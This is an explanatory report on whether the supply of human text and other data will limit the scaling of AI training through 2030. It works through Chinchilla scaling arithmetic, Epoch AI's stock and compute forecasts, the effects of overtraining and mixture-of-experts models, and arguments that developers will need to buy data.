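# Data scarcity as a limit on AI scaling through 2030

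## Why larger models need more data, and when human text runs out

Language models have improved over the past decade largely because developers trained them with more computation on more text. Developers can buy more chips and electricity, but people write new text at a fairly steady pace, and only part of it is public. Data would limit AI scaling if developers ran out of useful text while they could still afford larger training runs, because each further increase in computation would then improve their models less. The best-known estimates of when this might happen come from two versions of a paper by the research group Epoch AI. In the 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues moved the date to about 2028.

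### From computation to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large dataset, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. One complete run through the dataset is a pass. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In their notation, 2e29 means 2 followed by 29 zeros.

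For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A run with N parameters and D tokens therefore needs a total computation C of roughly

C = 6ND

This leaves open how a developer should divide a given budget between a larger model and more text. Until 2022 most developers favoured larger models, and nearly all of the largest systems trained on around 300 billion tokens, even though they differed widely in size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the split that gave the lowest loss at each budget. Using three methods of analysis, they found each time that parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion as the budget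 grows. They then tested this at full scale against Gopher, an existing model from their employer, DeepMind, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Using the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

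Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the usual rule of thumb for compute-optimal training:

D = 20N

The roughly constant ratio follows from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training on finite data. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so enlarging the model without adding data eventually uses more computation while barely reducing the loss. At the best split of a compute budget, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, D/N is (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla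 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio is 20 when the exponents are about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times as large as A.

Combining the two rules gives the data requirement for any budget. If N is D/20, then C = 6D²/20, and so

D = √(20C/6)

A hundred times more computation requires ten times more text. A training run of 2e29 FLOP, which a later Epoch AI report judged feasible by 2030, would need about 820 trillion tokens (the square root of 20 × 2e29 / 6) for a model with some 41 trillion parameters. For comparison, Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens.

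The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes only from experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues note in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that other groups have confirmed that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, but that a lower ratio of tokens to parameters seems best when the data are of higher quality. In the experiments behind *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), the best model size grew in proportion to the bytes of text, so the right number of tokens per parameter depends on how much text each token holds. Neither finding changes the projection much, because the data requirement varies with the square root of the ratio. An optimum of 40 would raise the projected 820 trillion tokens by about 40%.

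### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues start their estimate of the supply of human text from the number of pages in Google's index, the closest available measure of the public web's size. Google does not publish that number, so they inferred it from 100 words ranging from common to rare. They measured how often each word occurs in RefinedWeb, a large collection of clean web text, and retrieved Google's count of results for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the collection and Google reports 250 million results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. The median of their 100 estimates was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

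The next two steps convert pages into tokens. A web page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about four bytes. Multiplying the midpoints gives around 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion because it is the median of many results, each calculated from values drawn from the whole range of each input. The 95% interval runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues also made a narrower estimate, for Common Crawl, and a broader one, for the whole web. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use as raw material. It has 75 billion unique addresses, or 130 trillion tokens by the same conversion. For the whole web, they modelled how much text internet users have produced over the years, using world population, the share of people online and the output of each user, and arrived at 3,100 trillion tokens. Much of that text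 is on platforms that search engines cannot reach. The researchers doubt that developers will train on private text at scale, because it raises legal problems and is divided among competing companies. The closed platforms hold roughly as much text as the indexed web, and the researchers estimate that using it would delay the bottleneck by only a couple of years.

Not all raw tokens are worth training on, because the web is full of duplicates, advertising and garbled text. The forecast assumes that developers keep between 10 and 40% of it after filtering. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, so the forecast multiplies the stock by a factor of up to five. This gives an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. As a rough check, a fifth of the 510 trillion raw tokens is about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and multiplying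 by three for repetition brings that to 300 trillion. By this calculation, two thirds of the effective stock is repeated text, so the forecast depends heavily on experiments that measured how much models gain from a second or fourth pass over the same data.

### When one training run would use all of it

Villalobos and colleagues forecast the demand for data with an equal mixture of two projections. The first extends the historical growth of training datasets, which they put at a factor of 2.4 a year. Because that growth depended on an unusually fast increase in computation that may not last, the second projects the computation of the largest future training runs and derives dataset size from the Chinchilla rule. The two give similar growth rates, since the square-root formula has data growing about 2.2-fold a year if computation grows fivefold.

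The median projection is that datasets will reach the size of the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal training run on a dataset that size would use about 5e28 FLOP. By the formula above, such a run requires about 410 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the central estimate of the stock, which a run of 2.7e28 FLOP would already use up. If computation grows fivefold a year, the two runs are less than five months apart, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The timing of a 5e28 FLOP run also still looks plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. At that growth rate, a run 100 times larger would come a little under three years later, around mid-2028.

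In this forecast, human text "runs out" when a single training run uses a dataset as large as the whole stock. The text remains available for later models, but developers can no longer enlarge model and dataset together in the usual way. Progress could continue by other means. The simplest is undertraining, which means enlarging the model while the dataset stays fixed. In the loss formula, the parameter term then keeps shrinking towards zero while the data term stays constant. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could deliver the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. This would take two to three orders of magnitude more computation, and progress would slow over three to six years before reaching a plateau. The researchers expect developers to find better answers before the plateau,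 in synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient learning.

### How overtraining brings the date forward

The median of 2028 assumes compute-optimal training, but developers often have good reason to depart from it. Chinchilla's ratio gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but the developer must also run the model for users, which takes about two operations per parameter for every token it produces. A smaller model trained on more text needs more compute to reach the same quality but less to run. This is called overtraining, and the overtraining factor is the number of tokens per parameter divided by 20. Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, has 214 tokens per parameter and so an overtraining factor of about 10.

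With an overtraining factor of k, the data requirement becomes √(20kC/6). At the same computation, fivefold overtraining uses 2.2 times as many tokens to train a model 2.2 times smaller. An overtrained run therefore exhausts a given stock of tokens with k times less computation than a compute-optimal run, and developers reach that point sooner. How much sooner depends only on k and on how fast computation grows. If computation grows fivefold a year, fivefold overtraining brings the date forward by exactly one year, and hundredfold overtraining by nearly three. This agrees well with the dates Villalobos and colleagues give for their scenarios.

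| Overtraining factor | Tokens per parameter | Run that exhausts the stock | Year of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute-optimal) | 20 | 5e28 FLOP | 2028 |
| 5 | 100 | 1e28 FLOP | 2027 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5e26 FLOP | 2025 |

The factors of 5 and 100 come from a simple model of a developer's profits. Demand for the AI model's output rises with quality and falls with price, and the developer divides a fixed amount of computation between training and serving. If customers respond only mildly to price, the most profitable policy is close to Chinchilla's. Roughly doubling the price sensitivity leads to fivefold overtraining, and if customers are also more sensitive to quality, the most profitable factor rises to around 100. The analysis had no measurements of actual demand with which to choose between these cases.

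Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the training details of 257 models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Overtraining is clearly normal, but the extreme ratios belong to small models, which can reach thousands of tokens per parameter without coming near the limits of the stock of human text. The exhaustion date depends on the largest runs, where the ratios look lower. Epoch AI's dataset lists Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, an overtraining factor of two. It lists Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed in April 2025, with 5.2e25 FLOP and 30 trillion tokens. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of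 its parameters for each token, so these figures imply about 100 tokens per parameter in use, or a factor of five. The 2027 row of the table therefore seems to describe large runs better than the 2025 row, though the most advanced developers no longer publish the numbers needed to confirm this.

### How the forecast changed, and its weakest inputs

The first version of the paper, from October 2022, separated high-quality text from the rest. It counted books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and filtered web pages as high-quality, and estimated that they held about 9 trillion words, compared with 2 trillion in the largest training dataset of the time. Its median date for using up this text was 2024, and its range for low-quality text was 2030 to 2050. Epoch AI's summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), put the chance that a lack of data would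 significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%, based on a poll of colleagues.

The arithmetic of the 2022 forecast was about right. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the entire estimated stock of high-quality text. But the forecast underestimated how much text developers could use. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, and this alone raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments with training on the same text repeatedly raised it by another factor of two to five. Altogether, the estimated stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. This delayed the projected date of exhaustion by only four years, because datasets that grow 2.4-fold a year become thirty times larger in just under four years.

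The size of Google's index is the most uncertain number in the 2024 version, with a twelvefold range. Counts from Google's API were about twice those on its ordinary search page, and there is no obvious reason to trust one over the other. Yet by the same arithmetic, halving the index would bring the date forward by less than a year. It is also unclear why the index has fluctuated for a decade without rising, when the number of internet users and the size of Wikipedia both grow by about 2% a year. Dead links may offset new pages, Google may cap the index, or the method may miss the growth of the web outside the West. This hardly matters for a forecast that ends in 2028, because even 10% growth a year would add less than half to the stock over four years.

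The growth rate of demand is less certain. Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, well above the paper's 2.4-fold, and the faster rate would move the whole forecast earlier. That faster growth is less clear in recent individual models. The largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold in a year, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, and Microsoft's 2026 dataset was smaller, at 30 trillion. The table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day. The larger figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it is repetition or synthetic text.

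The remaining uncertainty is the definition of quality, which has already overturned the forecast once. The 2022 version had no independent measure of quality, so it defined high-quality text as the kind that developers put into their datasets. When developers learned to filter the web better, more existing text qualified and the estimated stock grew. The share of 10 to 40% in the 2024 version also reflects the filters of its time. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the exhaustion date by about a year and a half, and the true share for the models of 2028 may fall outside that range.

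## Epoch AI's case that data will not stop scaling by 2030

A shortage of power or chips might stop training runs from growing before any run uses all the available text. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024) compares these limits. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI concluded that this growth could technically continue until the end of the decade. Growth of 4.1-fold a year from 3.8e25 FLOP in 2024 leads to about 2e29 FLOP in 2030, and Epoch AI judged a run of that size likely to be feasible. It would use 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2e25 FLOP and itself used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI did not try to settle whether any company would spend that much.

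### Four limits on the largest run

The researchers projected the supply of each input in 2030, estimated how much of it one company could devote to a single run, and converted the result into FLOP. They assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that, for power, the best-supplied company would have a third of the capacity of US AI data centres and put 80% of that into one run. Because nearly every number was uncertain, they simulated many combinations of values. Each range below is an 80% interval.

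| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Power (training spread over many sites) | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP | Electricity for US data centres |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | Chip packaging and fast memory |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP | Text, images and video |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP | Time for steps that must happen in order |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, about 200 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, even after a 24-fold reduction in power from more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training. A single campus might obtain 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, while a run spread over many sites could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts.

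The next constraint was chip production, which is limited by advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The median projection was capacity for the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, enough for a training run of 9e29 FLOP.

Latency is a more distant limit. A model trains on data in batches, and each batch has to pass through all the model's layers before the next can start. This limits how many steps a company could complete in nine months, even with unlimited chips. Larger batches put more data into each step, but they stop helping beyond a certain size.

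### From text to images and video

The data estimate begins with the indexed web, which holds about 500 trillion tokens, roughly 30 times the 15 trillion in the largest known training dataset of the time. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow in proportion to data, so 30 times more data means 900 times more computation. A compute-optimal run on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7e25 FLOP, and 900 times that is about 6e28. Putting 500 trillion tokens directly into the formula gives 7.5e28, which the researchers rounded to 8e28. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would need text on that scale by about 2029.

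Text alone therefore falls slightly short of 2e29 FLOP. The researchers expected the stock of text to grow by about 7% a year, which would make it about 50% larger by 2030 and raise the limit to 1.7e29 FLOP. They also assumed that filtering would remove 80% of the text and that developers would compensate by training on the rest five times. Villalobos and colleagues had been less optimistic about filtering and repetition. Their estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens would support only 2.7e28 FLOP, or about 6e28 with the same growth to 2030.

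The researchers also added images and video. They estimated that there are about 10 trillion images, because people take roughly a trillion a year. They also estimated that there are about 10 trillion seconds of video, based mainly on YouTube, which holds some 14 billion videos averaging ten minutes each. The image figure probably overstates the amount of public data, since many photographs never leave the owner's phone.

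How many text tokens an image is worth is harder to estimate. Epoch's central guess was 22, based on an encoder that compresses a small image into 32 tokens. The encoder chooses each token from a list of 2^11, so each one carries 11 bits. A typical text tokenizer chooses from a list of 2^16, so each text token carries 16 bits, and 32 × 11/16 is 22. Epoch used the same figure for a second of video, although by file size a second of video holds only about a tenth as much as a high-resolution photograph. Images and seconds of video combined number twenty trillion, which at 22 tokens each comes to 440 trillion tokens. Epoch rounded this to 400 trillion. Audio would add perhaps 50 to 100 trillion.

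Images and video would thus nearly double the stock, and the formula would allow a run of 2.7e29 FLOP, about 3.5 times as large as with text alone. But the researchers wrote that images and video might each contribute as much as text, which would allow runs ten times as large. A tenfold increase requires about three times as much data, and their central figures give less than twice as much. Their conclusion still holds after this correction, because 2.7e29 is above 2e29, but the margin is much smaller.

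The answer also depends heavily on how many text tokens an image is worth, and the researchers considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. At 2 tokens, all the images and video add only 40 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text. That would fit what Villalobos and colleagues judged earlier, that these stocks are too small to prevent a bottleneck. At 290 tokens, they add 5.8 quadrillion, enough for a training run of about 1e31 FLOP.

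This helps to explain why the data range is so wide. To show how its upper end could come about, the researchers combined several favourable assumptions:

- The indexed web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text.
- There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video, worth 100 tokens each, which adds 4 quadrillion.
- The total of 6 quadrillion doubles to 12 quadrillion by 2030.
- Filtering removes 80%, leaving 2.4 quadrillion.
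- Developers train on the remainder for ten passes, for a total of 24 quadrillion effective tokens.

The researchers put the result at about 20 quadrillion tokens. Nine tenths of that is repetition, and they assume the tenth pass over the data is as useful as the first. Without repetition, the 2.4 quadrillion distinct tokens would support 1.7e30 FLOP, which is a hundredth of what ten equally useful passes would support but still more than eight times the target.

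### When data could bind first

Epoch AI gives two versions of its overall estimate, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens and 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion. Only the second matches the published range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, because 400 trillion tokens would support only 4.8e28 FLOP. The low end of both versions is roughly half the 820 trillion tokens that a compute-optimal run of 2e29 FLOP requires.

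The ranges in the table allow a rough estimate of how likely such a shortfall is. If each range is the middle 80% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a 2e29 run exceeds the supply is about one in two for power and about one in five for both chips and data. Power was therefore clearly the most likely limit. Chips ranked ahead of data only because the middle of their range is lower.

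Whether there will be enough data depends largely on how useful a visual token is compared with a text token. Assuming 50% growth by 2030, the central estimates are 750 trillion tokens of text and 660 trillion of images and video. Text would then meet nearly the whole requirement, and images and video could supply the rest if each visual token were worth a tenth of a text token. The more cautious adjustments of Villalobos and colleagues leave about 450 trillion effective tokens of text and 390 trillion of images and video. Each visual token would then have to be worth more than nine tenths of a text token to meet the requirement.

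The researchers also set aside two common practices that increase the demand for data: overtraining and mixture-of-experts models. With overtraining by a factor of five, a 2e29 FLOP run needs about 1.8 quadrillion tokens. Even if visual tokens are worth as much as text, the central estimates total only 1.4 quadrillion, enough for a run of 1.2e29 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models could exhaust the stock with a tenth of the computation or less if the right amount of data depends on all their parameters, not just those in use. The researchers left these models out because their scaling laws were poorly understood.

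A shortage of data would, however, restrict developers less abruptly than a shortage of power. A company cannot complete the run without enough electricity, but it can still undertrain a model if it lacks enough data. The data limits in the table therefore mark only the point where compute-optimal training ends.

### Whether other media can replace text

Counting images in text tokens does not show whether training on them improves a model's reasoning or writing. In 2024, the Epoch AI researchers cited experiments in which models trained on both speech and text did better than models trained on only one, and the benefit appeared to grow with scale. But they found little research on transfer between media and did not conclude that training on images or video would help with language.

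The safest way to use video for language is to transcribe it, but this yields little text. Even if all 10 trillion seconds of video contained non-stop speech at three tokens a second, the transcripts would total 30 trillion tokens, about 6% of the indexed web. The rest of the projected gain has to come from the images.

Token counts for video also vary enormously with the encoder. In a survey of data sources beyond human text, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Nvidia trained Cosmos, a family of models that simulate physical scenes, on 20 million hours of video, or about 9 quadrillion tokens. That is 125,000 tokens per second of video. At Epoch AI's rate of 22 tokens per second, the same video would count as 1.6 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Llama 3's dataset. Both figures can be correct for their purposes, but a model that predicts video needs far more visual detail than is likely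 to help with language. A large video dataset is therefore weak evidence that developers have found a substitute for text.

Epoch AI revisited the question in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025. Epoch AI now thought that frontier runs could use up public human text before 2030, and plausibly before 2027. It still expected enough data overall if either multimodal or synthetic data proved practical and worthwhile. It estimated that images, video and audio might multiply the public data stock by ten or more. In 2024, its central guess had been that each image or second of video was worth 22 text tokens. With that year's counts, each would have to be worth roughly 135 to 225 tokens for images and video to multiply the stock by ten, depending on whether the text stock is 300 or 500 trillion tokens.

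The researchers were more cautious about the value of the larger number. They noted that models still performed worse on images than on text, and fell below human level on visual questions simpler than the text questions they could answer. This gave developers a reason to add much more visual data in the near term, but the researchers were unsure whether developers would continue to do so. The argument for continued scaling is therefore weaker than the token totals suggest, because better vision might not improve a model's other abilities.

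The 2025 report also relied more on changes in training. Developers had begun to spend more computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores, and which needs far less human data. The researchers cited an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. If such training takes a growing share of the budget, total computation can keep rising while demand for human text rises more slowly. The 2024 estimate had left out synthetic data, and including it in 2025 made the conclusion less dependent on video.

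### The compute trend in late 2026

All these dates assume that training runs keep growing at least fourfold a year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is one check on that assumption. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company described it as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Parekh cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or 1e27 FLOP, and attributes the underlying estimates to Epoch AI. The figure is plausible because, at the chip speed and utilisation that the 2024 report assumed, 100,000 H100s would need a little under five months for such a run, and newer chips would need less.

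The trend line from 2024 gives 6.4e26 FLOP for 2026, so Astra is slightly ahead of it. From there, runs would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year to reach 2e29 FLOP by late 2030.

More recent comparisons are less favourable. If Astra is now the largest training run, the record has only doubled in the 14 months since Grok 4, previously the largest on Epoch AI's list. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still showed in November 2026, the record would have passed 3e27 FLOP. This gap does not prove a slowdown, because other companies may have trained larger models without any public estimate. But OpenAI's own models have also fallen behind their earlier pace. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP in 2025 to match the earlier pattern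 of GPT releases. OpenAI reached that scale about a year later, with Astra.

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra, the computation used to train OpenAI's flagship models grew about threefold a year. Four more years at that pace would lead to a training run of roughly 9e28 FLOP, which would need about 540 trillion tokens to be compute-optimal. Slower growth in computation would therefore ease the pressure on the data supply but not remove it.

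Compute-optimal training of Astra with 1e27 FLOP would take about 58 trillion tokens, and fivefold overtraining about 130 trillion. These are upper estimates because they assume that all the computation went into pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not give the share of each. If half the computation went into pretraining, the compute-optimal dataset would be 41 trillion tokens, slightly more than Qwen3's 36 trillion and well within the stock of human text.

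There are good reasons to expect slower growth later in the decade. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the model, because companies must first build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of past growth, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of nine months around 2027. Leading developers have also expanded faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend more directly on total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

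For the next two years, though, the hardware for much larger runs already exists or is under construction. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's list, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. With the 2024 assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, it could complete a run of about 9e27 FLOP, nine times the size of Astra, in three months. Compute-optimal pretraining at that scale would need about 180 trillion tokens. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A three-month pretraining run there would need about 280 trillion tokens, nearly the whole effective stock of human text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

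## The case that data is already the limiting input

Some researchers think data became scarce long before any training run came close to using all human text. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he reasoned that computing power keeps growing but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said it had run out.

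Taken literally, Sutskever's claim was premature. The largest publicly reported dataset at the time, used for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, held 18 trillion tokens, about a seventeenth of Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the effective stock of human text. He was closer to right about growth rates, since training computation was growing four- or fivefold a year and the text on the web by perhaps 7%.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, took the opposite view in November 2025, after the release of Gemini 3. In a post quoted in Tramel's *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), he rejected the popular belief that scaling was over, called the improvement over Gemini 2.5 "as big as we've ever seen" and saw "no walls in sight". But a better model is weak evidence that data is plentiful, because better filtering, a better architecture or synthetic text could produce the same gain.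 A month later, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of Gemini 3's pretraining leads, who had also worked on Chinchilla, discussed the move from "infinite data" to a data-limited regime on a podcast (Turck, *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead*, 2025).

In notes published under the name gdymind, an attendee recorded another answer from the Gemini team. Asked whether pretraining data was running out, a team member replied "I don't quite buy it" and explained that Gemini trained on only part of the available video. The unused video is useful for language only if training on video improves language ability. A lecturer at Stanford took a middle position, saying that data constraints have not been acute so far but that computation is growing much faster than data.

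### Depue's argument

Will Depue made the case at greater length in his July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, in which he asks what a data-collection project as ambitious as Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, would look like. Depue worked at OpenAI for nearly three years, on the video generator Sora and on the later training stages of models including o3 and GPT-5. On his website, he announces his departure and lists no position at a company that sells data. He discloses no investments on the site or in the essay, though he recommends data-labelling companies in the essay as a bet on AI progress.

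Depue calls the internet a one-time subsidy because people spent decades putting text online for their own reasons, and AI developers then got a nearly perfect training set for free. He estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and argues that people add new high-quality text far too slowly to keep up with demand.

Reinforcement learning gave developers a second source of training data, because the web also held many mathematics and coding problems with answers that software can check. Depue writes that developers are quickly running out of hard ones. This kind of training compares a model's attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Models therefore use up the useful problems as they improve. Replacements have to be harder and still come with a reliable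 check, and according to Depue, human experts already produce a large fraction of them.

Depue's claim, if right, weakens Epoch AI's 2025 argument that more reinforcement learning would let computation grow with little human data. But he does not estimate how many hard problems remain or how fast models exhaust them. A small number of problems may also be enough for a lot of training, as the estimate for DeepSeek's R1 suggests.

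The third part of the argument concerns unpublished knowledge, which Depue calls the "dark matter of the internet." It includes undocumented procedures, private records and the practical know-how in people's heads. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would still lack this information, so he does not expect better algorithms to remove the need to collect it. He also considers progress on such algorithms too slow and unpredictable to plan around.

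Developers will therefore have to buy data or pay people to create it. Depue estimates that they already spend about $7 billion a year with outside vendors, not counting internal projects, and forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. He gives no source for the $7 billion, but mentions a rumour that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, has revenue of $2 billion. That would be more than a quarter of the total.

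The forecast is imprecise. Depue considers growth of more than tenfold reasonable, but ten times $7 billion is only $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion would take 14-fold growth, which means spending would have to nearly double every year for four years. He also argues that developers should invest as much in data as in computation because both are equally important. But under the Chinchilla rule, data was just as important when web text cost almost nothing. The best split of a budget depends on what each input costs and how much an extra dollar spent on it improves the model.

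### Missing coverage

A developer can run short of data in two ways. It may have too few tokens to enlarge the model and its dataset together, or it may have hundreds of trillions of tokens but lack coverage of a field because few of them show how people do a particular job.

Depue believes that current models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good data for those tasks. Depue's example of a field with good data is software. Public repositories contain code along with its revision history, programmers discuss their mistakes in open forums, and automated tests show whether a program works. Most of accountants' working material stays inside their firms, and most medical records are also kept private.

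Nobody has tested this, and it may be too optimistic. Developers can buy old ledgers, but they also need a way to score a model's attempts. Checking a judgement about a doubtful debt is much harder than running a program. Depue counts scored tasks as part of coverage, and for some professions they may be harder to obtain than the records.

The owners of private data also have reasons not to sell. Zeff (2025), in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, reports that AI developers have begun to pay former senior employees of investment banks, consultancies and law firms for their industry knowledge, which avoids expensive contracts with the firms themselves. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, suggested that a bank such as Goldman Sachs might not welcome models that can automate its business. His explanation is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in it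 because Mercor sells the alternative to those contracts.

A small specialist dataset may be more useful than its size suggests. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that models tolerated substantially more repetition of scarce data from one field when the rest of the training mix was general text. Larger models also learned more from the same limited data. This helps in fields with some written material, but not where the knowledge was never recorded.

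Depue's evidence on coverage concerns what models can do more than how large training runs can become. Without accounting records, a developer could still train on 800 trillion tokens of other material and get a larger model that was better at many things but poor at accounting. Depue's main conclusion, that data collection will set the pace at which AI automates the economy, could be true even if Epoch AI is right that power will limit the largest run first. Missing data could also limit the size of runs indirectly, because developers may stop paying for larger ones if the resulting models do not gain the skills that customers want.

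One of Depue's readers replied that models could learn on the job. A model working inside an accounting firm would have access to records the firm refuses to sell, and the firm could keep whatever the model learned. This would address Depue's point about unpublished knowledge, because the data would never have to reach the developer. It would require models that keep learning reliably after release, and the developer could not combine what models learned from different customers. Another reader noted that a fruit fly learns to avoid an odour after a single shock, so the need for enormous datasets may come from current architectures. More efficient learning would get more out of existing text, but it would not supply missing facts about a particular firm or patient.

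### Whether mixture-of-experts models need more data

Another argument is that the mixture-of-experts design, the most common one for large models, worsens the shortage of tokens. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have far more parameters without using more computation per token. Tramel, who works on synthetic data at Nvidia, told students at UC Berkeley in February 2026 that this design "accelerates" the data wall. If a router divides the text evenly among 64 experts and picks one for each token, each expert trains on 1/64 of the text.

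Tramel also argues that the data requirement grows with a model's total parameters, including those that are idle for a given token. The models in his survey trained on roughly 614 tokens per active parameter but only 36 per total parameter, which implies that they had about 17 times as many total parameters as active ones. If Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter applied to total parameters, the effect would be the same as seventeenfold overtraining. A run of about 3e27 FLOP, three times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, would then use up the stock of human text. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would bring the 2028 date forward by about 21 months.

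The best experimental evidence comes from *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. At each size, every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but some were trained only on fresh text while others made many passes over a smaller set.

| Passes over the data | Result |
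|---|---|
| 1 | Mixture-of-experts models beat dense models |
| 4 | Mixture-of-experts models begin to suffer from repetition |
| 8 | Dense models begin to suffer slightly |
| 16 | Mixture-of-experts models are still ahead |
| 32 | Dense models are ahead |

The harm from repeating text depended mainly on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters was about as sensitive to repetition as mixture-of-experts models with a similar total, even though those used only 80 million per token. This supports part of Tramel's argument, but Jha and colleagues measured the damage from repeated text, not how much fresh text is compute-optimal. Their mixture-of-experts models remained the better choice up to 16 passes over the same text, so a developer short of text would still have reason to use them.

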